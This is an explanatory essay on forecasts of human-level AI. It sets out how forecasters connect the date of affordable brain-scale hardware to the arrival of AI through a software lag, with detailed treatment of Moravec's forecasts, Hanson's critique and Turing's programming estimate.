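# The software lag in AI forecasts: from the date of brain-scale hardware to the date of human-level AI

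## Hardware dates, arrival dates and three ways to connect them

Several of the best-known forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence, meaning machines that can do the mental work people do, start with an estimate of how much computing a human brain performs each second. The forecaster then extends the historical trend in computer prices to find the year in which a machine that fast becomes affordable. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, popularised such forecasts in the late twentieth century.

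Human-level AI needs a program as well as a fast enough computer. Nobody knew how to write that program when these forecasts appeared, so each forecast allows time, explicitly or implicitly, for researchers to work it out. The allowances range from almost nothing to thirty years. Some recent models replace the delay with a yearly rate of improvement in algorithms.

### The terms

Brain-scale hardware is a computer whose processing rate equals a stated estimate of the human brain's, and the estimate must be stated because estimates differ so much. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, scaled up from the retina to reach 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) for the whole brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, gave a range of typical estimates from Moravec's figure to a thousand times that. Later writers mostly count floating-point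 operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and gave a probability under 10% that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹.

The affordability threshold is the price at which a forecaster counts the hardware as available. It might be the cost of the world's largest supercomputer, a research group's budget, or $1,000. Carlsmith's 2020 price list shows how much this choice matters. The Fugaku supercomputer, at about $1 billion, performed about 4×10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 400 times his best guess of 10¹⁵ for the brain. Ten V100 chips, at roughly $10,000 each, reached about 10¹⁵ on paper, so a well-funded laboratory could also match that estimate. A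 budget of $1,000 bought only a hundredth of that speed.

Three more terms follow from those two:

- The hardware date is the year in which brain-scale hardware reaches the chosen affordability threshold.
- The arrival date is the year in which AI meets the forecaster's stated standard of human-level performance.
- The software lag is the arrival date minus the hardware date, whether the forecaster states it or leaves the reader to do the subtraction.

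All of this concerns the speed needed to *run* a program, measured in FLOP per second. Modern AI also needs computation for training, in which developers run a neural network over and over on examples and adjust it as they go, instead of writing out its behaviour by hand. Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained on about 5 million games of Go. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

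The two quantities are easy to confuse but differ greatly. Suppose that training a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP. A single brain-scale computer, at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would need about 3,000 years to do this, and a developer who wanted to finish in a hundred days would need nearly 12,000 such computers. So someone may be able to afford to run a brain-sized program long before anyone can afford to train it. The older forecasts estimated only when someone could afford to run one.

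### How far a disagreement about the brain moves the date

Suppose one dollar buys a speed P today, and that the speed a dollar buys doubles every d years. After t years a budget B buys B × P × 2^(t/d). The hardware date arrives when this equals the requirement R, so

t = d × log₂(R / (B × P)).

If the brain does k times more computing than the forecaster supposed, R becomes kR and the date moves later by d × log₂(k) years. A budget k times larger moves the date earlier by the same amount. A thousandfold disagreement about the brain therefore moves the date by about ten doubling times, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

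How many years that comes to depends on the doubling time, which has changed. Moravec put it at two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measured 1.7 years for AI chips bought between 2023 and 2025, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3.

| Doubling time | Period | Delay if the brain needs 10 times more | Delay if it needs 1,000 times more |
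|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | late 1990s (Moravec) | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 18 months | 1980s (Moravec) | 5 years | 15 years |
| 1.7 years | 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 5.6 years | 17 years |
| 2 years | 1950s–1970s (Moravec) | 6.6 years | 20 years |

In a 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom applied the same arithmetic to whole brain emulation, the idea of scanning a brain and running a copy of it as software. They gave each level of detail in the simulation its own computing requirement and date. If prices followed the trend for ordinary computers, $1 million would buy 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 2023 and 10¹⁸ in 2042. On the faster trend for supercomputers, the years were 2008 and 2019. A thousandfold larger requirement therefore delayed the date by 19 years on the first trend and 11 on the second, and a thousandfold larger budget, $1 billion,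 brought it forward by 19.1 or 11.1 years.

Sandberg and Bostrom reasoned that if a tenfold error adds only about five years, exact numbers are unnecessary. That is fair when asking whether the hardware will come this century, but less so when estimating the software lag. The lag is typically ten or twenty years long, and a thousandfold disagreement about the hardware needed to match the brain moves its start by a similar amount.

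Uncertainty about current prices and growth rates widens the window further. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) sets its threshold at the cost of a human worker, $100 an hour, and uses the formula above in a different notation. It puts the hardware date between 2003 and 2058. This window is 55 years wide because the high and low inputs differ by a combined factor of about 3,000, and at the slowest growth rate considered, price-performance takes nearly five years to double.

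Training budgets also grow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a rate that amounts to a thousandfold increase in a little over four years. Cheaper chips account for less of this growth than spending on training, which has risen about 3.5-fold a year. A forecaster who assumes a fixed budget and falling prices will therefore date a large training run much too late if developers keep raising their budgets.

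### Serial: the software work starts when the hardware arrives

In the simplest structure the forecaster adds two numbers:

arrival date = hardware date + lag.

The reasoning is that researchers can't do much towards a brain-sized program until they have a machine that can run it. As a hypothetical example for all three structures, suppose that brain-scale hardware reaches the $1,000 threshold in 2022 and that the software takes ten years. If work on the software starts only then, human-level AI arrives in 2032.

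Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out the argument in this form and attributed versions of it to Moravec and others. The argument is that exponential improvement will deliver cheap brain-scale hardware within several decades, and researchers will then probably develop the software within another two decades, so human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060. Sandberg (2010) used rounder figures when he summarised their talk in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*, with cheap hardware by, for example, 2040 and human-level AI within 30 years of it. Because both versions say "within", the lags of 20 and 30 years are maximums, and the wait might be short.

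Sandberg reports that critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, arguing that good hardware will not obviously lead to good software. The serial structure is open to this objection because any change in the hardware date moves the arrival date by the same amount. In the invented example, if the hardware comes in 2027 instead of 2022, the AI comes in 2037 instead of 2032. Someone who doubts that software researchers are waiting for the hardware has no reason to accept that five-year delay.

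### Parallel: both proceed at once

Such a doubter can give the software a calendar of its own. Hardware and software then advance side by side, and AI arrives when the slower of them is finished:

arrival date = the later of the hardware date and the software date.

If the hardware date is still 2022 but researchers are on course to finish the software in 2030 whatever happens to chip prices, AI arrives in 2030. The software lag is then eight years, a figure calculated from the two dates rather than assumed. If the hardware is delayed to 2027, AI still arrives in 2030 and the lag shrinks to three years. If it is delayed to 2035, hardware becomes the bottleneck, AI arrives in 2035, and the lag is zero.

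In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) built a forecast this way. Emulation arrives once there is a fast enough computer that some project can afford, a scanner that can capture a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg drew values for each at random, with budgets between $1 million and $1 billion, and repeated the exercise 100,000 times. Hardware came last in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When he used a different historical dataset on computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51% and hardware in 32%. The inputs are largely his own guesses, as he acknowledges, so the percentages are weak evidence about the real bottleneck, but they show that changing one dataset can change which requirement is most often last.

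When the software comes last, computers keep getting cheaper until it arrives. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* calls the result a hardware overhang, meaning that there is already enough computing power to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody works out the software for one. In the invented example, prices halve every year, so the money that would have run one system in 2022 runs 256 in 2030. Researchers may instead have the software while the hardware is still very expensive, and then the first human-level systems are costly and few.

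### Exchange: better algorithms lower the requirement

The serial and parallel structures both assume that the hardware requirement is fixed at the brain's speed and that researchers either have the software or lack it. But some programs are better than others. AI Impacts notes in passing that software using its hardware more efficiently than a brain does can run on weaker hardware, and that stronger hardware may make up for less efficient software. So human-level AI might arrive before or after computers match the brain's speed.

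Some forecasters quantify how far better algorithms can substitute for hardware. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and its halving time is how long that computation takes to fall by half. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms, so doubling both the hardware and the efficiency quadruples effective compute.

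Go back to 2012 in the invented example. With yearly doubling and a hardware date of 2022, a $1,000 computer in 2012 is a thousandfold too slow. Hardware alone closes the gap in ten years. Now let the requirement also halve every two years. Each year contributes one doubling from hardware and half a doubling from algorithms, and the ten doublings take 10 / 1.5 years, or a little under seven. AI arrives in 2018. By then computers are about 100 times faster for the money and the programs need about a tenth of the computation, and 100 times 10 makes the thousand. In general, if hardware doubles every h years and the requirement halves every s years, a k-fold shortfall closes in

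t = log₂(k) / (1/h + 1/s).

The hardware date is still 2022 when measured against the original requirement, which makes the software lag negative by more than three years. If the requirement is instead whatever the best algorithms need at the time, the hardware date is 2018 and the lag is zero by construction. The forecast therefore has no fixed hardware date from which to count a lag, and the two-year halving time accounts for software progress, as the ten-year allowance did in the serial forecast.

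The invented halving time of two years is slow by recent measurements. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which halves the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every five months.

The exchange structure fits machine learning better than it would have fitted the AI of the 1970s because machine learning systems are trained. Carlsmith points out that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. Part of the difficulty of finding the software can then be measured in FLOP, which have a price, and a forecaster can ask when someone will be able to pay it. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra built her biological-anchors model around that question.

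Trading hardware against algorithms works only if today's methods would eventually reach human level with enough computing power, even if the amount needed were enormous. If a necessary idea is missing, no amount of computing power will be enough, and the forecaster must still guess when somebody will have that idea. In his 2010 summary, Sandberg leans towards this second possibility. He describes algorithmic inventions as rare and hard to hurry, and doubts that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten.

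### What has to be fixed before a lag means anything

In the serial and parallel cases, which do have a hardware date, the lag still depends on two choices that forecasters often make without stating them.

The hardware date depends partly on the affordability threshold. Grace (2015), in AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, took Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, 100 million MIPS, and asked when hardware of that speed became cheaper to run than a person who costs $100 an hour. The answer was about 2009. Moravec's graph of computing power per $1,000, extended to the time of writing, reached only around 2.3 million MIPS, more than fortyfold short of his estimate for the brain. By the $100-an-hour threshold, the hardware date was six years in the past, so the software lag was already at least six years. By the $1,000 threshold, with the same brain estimate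 and similar prices, the hardware date was still more than five doublings away and the lag had not begun.

The other choice is what counts as arrival. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* notes that the term's meaning has changed since the time when only technical papers used it. A forecaster who names a test may also need to specify the conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning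 between requests.

In the invented example, the choice of price threshold and the choice of standard for human-level AI together change the lag more than fourfold. Because $1 million buys a thousand times as much computing power as $1,000, the hardware date is 2012 at the $1 million threshold and 2022 at the $1,000 one. Suppose that AI passes a demanding written examination in 2026 and can do any desk job in 2030. The software lag is then 4, 8, 14 or 18 years, depending on the threshold and standard, even if forecasters agree on when every event happens. To compare two forecasters' lags, a reader first has to convert them to the same price and the same standard. The formula for shifting a hardware date converts between prices, but no comparable formula converts between standards, because no price trend links passing an examination to doing a job.

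## Moravec's case for almost no lag

Among the forecasters who start from the brain's processing power, Hans Moravec allowed the least time for software. Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI programs improve about as fast as the computers available to AI researchers. If so, a forecast doesn't need to add time for software, because researchers will have human-level software at about the time they can afford a machine as fast as a brain.

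Moravec came to this view at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1970s, while writing a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles using a camera. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) wrote that the program took several minutes per image, and that he often had to process tens of images to learn whether a change had helped. Many of his better ideas would have made the program 10 or 100 times slower, so that runs took days or weeks, and he couldn't reasonably try them. Faster machines would let researchers run more experiments and write less efficient programs. A vision routine in the convenient language Lisp needed 10 to 100 times the computing of a hand-tuned one, but was much easier to write. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly," and that aircraft designers learned most about wings after flying some bad ones.

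His adviser, John McCarthy, who had founded the laboratory, thought the opposite. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still held that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". In his view, if a program needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its designers have not understood how to do the task efficiently. He reported that most AI researchers believed the field needed new fundamental ideas, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level AI would come. In 1987 he had estimated that it would take between 5 and 500 years.

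On McCarthy's view, the hardware date was no later than about 1977, so by 2007 the software lag had already lasted 30 years, with no foreseeable end. Moravec thought the hardware date was still decades away. In his 2000 essay *ripples and puddles*, he conceded that a view like McCarthy's can seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

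The journal that published Moravec's 1998 paper also published an exchange between him and his readers. The economist Robin Hanson, who opened it, wrote in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that the paper had made him seriously consider becoming more hopeful about AI timescales, but complained that Moravec had not answered the obvious objections. Much of what follows comes from Moravec's attempts to answer them.

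### From the retina to a date before 2030

Moravec chose the retina because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and because robot vision programs did a similar job. The calculation in Moravec's paper has four steps:

1. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it refreshes them about ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection.
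3. A million detections, at 100 instructions each, ten times a second, come to a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's estimate is the computing speed needed by efficient programs that do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons. It allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec thought too few to simulate a real one. As a check on the estimate, he cited the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion with about a thirtieth of that speed.

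The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. In the peer commentary, Anders Sandberg pointed out that the retina is unusually regular and optimised tissue, and that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be too small, although scaling by neuron count would make it even smaller. His own rough count of signals between groups of cortical neurons gave 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than neuron count because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one. A hundredfold error in either direction moves the hardware date by 6.6 doublings.

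To turn the estimate into a date, Moravec suggested a price of about $1,000 for the computer, reasoning that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. In 1997, a personal computer costing a few thousand dollars ran at a little over 100 MIPS, roughly a millionth of the 100 million MIPS in his estimate. Closing that gap takes about 20 doublings, which would be complete in about 2017 at one doubling a year, 2027 at one every 18 months, and 2037 at one every two years. Moravec himself predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

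Moravec expected supercomputers to pass the same mark much sooner, by about 2008, but didn't think anyone would use them for this. He saw no reason to use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when there are already millions of people. A commenter, David Villa, replied that $20 million was a modest price for proving that machine intelligence is possible, and that a little more might buy a system able to improve itself. Moravec thought the real cost would be at least hundreds of millions, and that nobody with that much money saw enough need for AI. He also reasoned that computing power grows only in proportion to spending but exponentially with time, so he was content to go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

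The $1,000 buys a computer to run a program, and Moravec foresaw that training one would take more computing power. He imagined factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's, that would learn from large collections of examples and pass the results to every robot sold. By his arithmetic, this hardly affects the date, because when a robot's computer costs $1,000, the factory's costs $1 million.

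### How the date moved between 1974 and 1998

By then, Moravec had been making such forecasts for more than twenty years and had repeatedly moved the date later. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recounted the successive forecasts from memory.

| Version | Brain estimate, operations per second | Machine | Hardware date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
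| End of the 1970s | no new figure | A supercomputer, given the effort that went into weapons laboratories | about 2000 |
| 1988, *Mind Children* | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998, *Robot* | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

Moravec first proposed a crash programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings. His later memory of its cost differs from his 1978 essay, which estimated that matching a brain would take a million small computers at $1,000 each, or a billion dollars in total at the prices of the day. He expected prices to fall a thousandfold in ten years, which would reduce the total to a million dollars.

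The hardware date moved about 46 years later between the first and last versions of Moravec's forecast, mostly because he lowered the assumed price of the computer. Cutting the budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000, a factor of about three million, adds between 21 and 22 doublings to the computing power needed per dollar. The hundredfold rise in his estimate of the brain's computing power adds another 6.6. At 18 months each, 28 doublings take 42 years. Moravec lowered the price because no Apollo-style project for AI had appeared, and by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI looked unlikely to him.

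None of these revisions adds time for software. In the 1974 plan, researchers would evolve the algorithms on the computer as it grew, and later versions kept this assumption. The forecast therefore depended as much on research budgets as on chips. By Moravec's reasoning, someone who foresaw a rich company building an AI supercomputer should have chosen a much earlier date.

### What *Mind Children* forecast

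Readers still disagree about what Moravec predicted in his 1988 book. Scene Wiki's *Hans Moravec*, an index to the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a 2022 post that says he "predicted human-level AI by 2010". Other readers say the book forecasts human-level AI in 2028, and still others say it gives a date only for the hardware.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform 10 trillion operations per second. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he wrote, $10 million would buy a supercomputer of that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would match it by 2030. Both dates are for the hardware.

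His forecast for the machines themselves was later and vaguer. Kirkus Reviews quoted the book's opening claim in October 1988: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." That means by 2038. According to the publisher's description, which appears in Social Science Research Council's *Mind Children*, he expected human equivalence in machines within forty years, or by 2028. Moravec (1998) also used the forty-year figure in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalling that the 1988 book had "rescheduled" humanlike performance for $10,000 personal computers in forty years.

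Moravec applied his zero lag only to machines that he expected AI researchers to own, so the book did not predict human-level AI by 2010. A reader who applies the lag to the supercomputer gets that date. The mistake is easy to make because Moravec, who expected the software to be ready when the hardware was, switched freely between "a humanlike computer" and "humanlike performance".

The implied software lag depends on the same choice of computer. The lag is eight years if it runs from the $1,000 computer of 2030 to 2038, when robots are common, and the forty-year version has no lag. If it starts from the $10 million supercomputer, the lag is at least 28 years for the 2038 date and at least 18 for the forty-year version.

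### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec claimed in 1998 that software would keep up with hardware, so he had to explain why AI had achieved so little while computers improved so much. He argued that AI researchers had not had the improved computers. He wrote that general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed close to 1 MIPS.

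| Period | Typical AI machine | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Until 1990, as computing became less expensive, laboratories bought cheaper machines for more people. After that they had no reason to buy even cheaper ones, and the computing power available to each program began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998.

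Hanson asked whose computer determined the pace of AI progress. If it was the median researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing the rest. If it was the fastest machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec had to show that its speed had also stayed flat, and Hanson thought that AI researchers had used Connection Machines, which were large parallel computers, before 1990.

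In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running a robot mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while his desktop workstation gave 20. He said other users had much the same experience. Real supercomputers were few, and most were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have multiplied their computing power by 100, worth about seven years of progress, but he guessed that the political damage would have cut funding by 90%.

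Hanson noticed that this didn't rescue the argument. A tenth of the money spread over a hundredth of the researchers still leaves each with ten times as much, so by Moravec's logic progress should have been faster even after the cut. Moravec conceded that if someone gave a few researchers an enormous computer overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore", but he still thought that computing power determined the pace of progress under the conditions of 1998.

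Moravec's account of the machines holds up well against Hanson's questions, but we can learn little from it about the software lag. With hardware fixed at 1 MIPS, Moravec would expect slow progress, and so would McCarthy if the field lacked the right ideas. Choosing between their explanations requires evidence from a period when AI researchers' computers did get faster.

### Whether abilities followed the hardware

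The 1990s were such a period, and Moravec thought the result was plain. In the 1980s mobile robots could not reliably cross a room, and by 1998 they were driving across the country. His 1998 paper ranks machine vision tasks by the computing speed they need. With 1 MIPS a program can follow a white line, with 10 it can follow a complex grey patch, and with 100 it can follow a road. He expected 1,000 to be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. At 10,000 a program could find objects in clutter, which existing programs could do at 10 MIPS in an hour or so. That last case is good evidence for his view, because the software existed and only needed faster hardware.

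Text and speech recognition followed a similar course. When ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, programs appeared that could read most printed text using hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared after computers passed 100 MIPS. In 1996 the theorem-proving program EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

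Hanson objected that Moravec had shown that speed mattered in fields known for needing it, and had then extended the conclusion to all of intelligence. Many AI researchers had long avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because those fields seemed to need fast computers. They worked instead in fields where they thought the obstacle was knowledge, and they blamed slow progress on how much of it somebody would have to encode. If they were right, a fast computer would not help them much.

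Moravec replied that McCarthy and other pioneers had made "a giant mistake" in trying to capture only the conscious surface of thought. He said most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether Moravec agreed that collecting this knowledge might not speed up as hardware did.

Moravec never quite answered this, but he did say that bigger AI systems would take far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted, and that he hoped a commercial robot industry would pay for it. This is a large concession, because chip prices don't determine how fast an industry grows. His own paper gives an example. The speech program Sphinx II, which a Carnegie Mellon group demonstrated in 1992, needed about 100 MIPS of special circuitry and hundreds of hours of recorded speech from thousands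 of volunteers.

### Evolution as evidence of a path

Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, attacked the emphasis on speed more directly. He wrote in the peer commentary that the Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and "not much came out of it". He said researchers still did not know how to represent complex knowledge, time and space, or how to assemble the vast number of facts behind common sense. In his view, both speed and the right structure were necessary, and the structure was fairly simple in chess, harder in Go, and harder still in everyday thinking.

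Moravec first replied by asking whether a mouse, whose brain is a thousandth the size of a person's, could ever reach human intelligence. He estimated that AI researchers had been trying to reach it with machines a hundred million times less powerful than needed. This is a fair reply to McCarthy, who thought the old machines were sufficient, but it doesn't answer Duch, who had already agreed that speed was necessary.

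His second answer, which does address structure, is that evolution produced human intelligence by small steps, each useful to the animal that took it, so a path of small steps exists. If blind trial and error could follow it, engineers should be able to as well, especially as they can look at the biological answers. He also estimated that evolution's search had involved no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including all the failures. He had made a related argument in the 1978 essay, that if a device is too difficult for human technology to design, we shouldn't expect to find it in nature either.

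The argument is good evidence that the software is possible and need not arrive in one stroke of genius. This counts against McCarthy's request, which Moravec recalled as a joke, for two Newtons and three Einsteins. The argument is much weaker evidence about when the software will arrive. If engineers had to repeat all 10¹⁸ trials, a thousand researchers working for 20 years would each have to run 5 × 10¹³ a year. Moravec assumed that they needed far fewer because engineering had already made much of the necessary progress, but he had no estimate of how many remained.

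Moravec also didn't need to know what the finished software would look like to make his forecast. In 1998 he expected specialised control and learning systems to suit robots much better than neural networks. In an interview summarised by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (*40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了*, 2026), he said AI was broadly on the course he had forecast, but admitted he had expected modular programs, with people coding each ability. If computing power sets the pace, a forecaster can be wrong about the method and still be right about the date. But without a method in mind, the forecaster can't list the remaining work or say how long it will take.

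### A thousand researchers or ten

Moravec wrote down a small model in response to Hanson's questions. It is the closest he came to stating his assumption about software exactly. In the model, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with its support. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS in year 1, the cost of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. With 1,000 researchers, each at a standard workstation, AI arrives in about year 20, when the workstation reaches the required speed.

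Suppose the funder dismisses some researchers and gives their computing to the rest. Each doubling of a researcher's computing brings the hardware date forward by a year. The first three columns below are Moravec's, and the last is the number of researchers multiplied by the years they have.

| Researchers | Computing each, compared with a standard workstation | Hardware is fast enough in | Researcher-years available by then |
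|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | year 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 | year 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 | year 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 | year 14 | 140 |

Moravec didn't believe that ten people, with 140 researcher-years between them, could make all the discoveries that a thousand people would have 20,000 researcher-years to make. He wrote that success depends partly on luck, and that luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets". Even if the ten succeeded, their AI would cost $10 million a year to run, and few people could use it until prices had fallen for several more years.

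The model predicts when the hardware will arrive but only assumes that the software will be ready by then. Moravec had a reason to think that 140 researcher-years were too few, but none to think that 20,000 were enough. If the job takes 40,000, the thousand researchers will finish in year 40, and the software lag will be 20 years.

Hanson called it the start of a model but said it lacked an economic "production function", which would give the rate of successful trials for any number of researchers and any computer speed. Combined with the number of trials needed and the expected improvement in hardware, this function would give the best research plan and an arrival date.

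A simple function of the kind economists use shows how much depends on it. Let N be the number of researchers and M the computing each one has, and suppose that

rate of successful trials = Nᵃ × Mᵇ,

where *a* measures how much extra people help and *b* how much extra computing helps. In every row of the table N times M is 1,000, because Moravec moves the same computers among fewer people. The rate is therefore proportional to N^(a − b). If *a* equals *b*, dismissing researchers makes no difference to the rate. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, ten researchers make discoveries at a tenth of the speed of a thousand. If *b* is zero, as it would be in a field where knowledge is the only obstacle, faster computers don't help the search at all.

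Moravec's thesis requires *b* to be large. His lottery-ticket argument also requires *a* to be larger than *b*, since otherwise the ten researchers with supercomputers would do at least as well as the thousand. Both conditions can hold, but his evidence from the 1990s doesn't measure *a* or *b*.

Hanson added an extreme case. If extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. A million people would get through 20,000 researcher-years in about a week. In practice, later discoveries depend on earlier ones, so some of the work has to happen in sequence. A forecast of almost no lag assumes that researchers can do nearly all of that sequential work on computers too slow to run the finished program.

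### The lag inside the robot schedule

Moravec did have a plan for the sequence, and it takes longer than his model. His book *Robot*, finished in 1998, describes four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting a decade. According to its preface, the first has a lizard's sense of space, the second adds a mouse's adaptability, the third a monkey's imagination and the fourth human reasoning. He expected the first around 2010, which puts the fourth around 2040. His *Scientific American* article "Rise of the Robots" gives the same date for a freely moving machine with a person's intellectual abilities. Elon University's collection of old predictions also records him telling *Wired* in 1995 that by 2040 robots would match or beat people at every job.

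Yet Moravec also expected $1,000 computers to match the brain before 2030, which leaves a software lag of at least ten years in his schedule at that price. The lag is 32 years if measured from about 2008, when he expected supercomputers to be powerful enough. There is almost no lag in the peer commentary, where he spoke of AI around 2020, because computing power doubles every year in its model and the model ends when the hardware is ready.

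The gap appears at the mouse stage too. By Moravec's conversion, a brain a thousandth the size of a person's is equivalent to 100,000 MIPS, and he expected single chips to exceed that by about 2008. He expected mouselike robots around 2020, some ten years after the chips.

Moravec said that he spaced the generations evenly by matching each animal's brain to the steady rise of computer power. He knew that evolution had not moved at an even pace. It took 300 million years to go from something as simple as an insect to something like a lizard, another 150 million to reach the mouse stage, 70 million more to reach the monkey and a last 50 million to reach the human. He also estimated that information technology was retracing this history about ten million times faster. At that speed the four stages would take 30, 15, 7 and 5 years, and since he placed the robots of 1998 at the insect stage, the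 human stage would come in about 2055. He suspected that the stages would get shorter in this way, though not necessarily with the same total, and warned that his schedule was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

Moravec's forecast also depended on robots selling. He expected each step towards intelligence to make robots more useful to buyers, and the income to pay for the next step. He admitted that this had already gone wrong once. In 1988 several small companies were making robots for cleaning, security and transport, and he had hoped they would go on to build machines that could find their own way around. Customers weren't interested, and the companies failed in the same years that the computers available to robot researchers began to improve quickly.

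## Software on its own schedule: Turing and Bostrom

Moravec expected software to keep pace with computers, so he never estimated the programming work directly. Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory of the digital computer in the 1930s, had made such an estimate in 1950. Nick Bostrom made another in 1997, for the neuroscience needed to copy the brain's methods. Both forecasts have the parallel structure, in which AI arrives when the later of hardware and software is ready.

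### A billion digits by the end of the century

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions.

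Turing set his hardware target in terms of storage. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end and thought most of the capacity held visual memories, so 10⁹ digits should be enough for the imitation game. The Manchester computer held about 165,000 digits, and he considered 10⁷ practicable with existing techniques.

Turing thought computers were probably fast enough already, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. This comparison is poor because a brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells working at the same time, while the computers he described carried out one instruction after another.

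Turing based his programming estimate on his own output of about a thousand digits a day. He wrote that about sixty workers might produce the billion digits in fifty years "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". His arithmetic is right if they work every day of the year, which would yield 1.1 billion digits. At 250 days a year, the job needs eighty people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*, puts the total at 3,000 programmer-years, which he calls tiny by the standards of many modern software systems.

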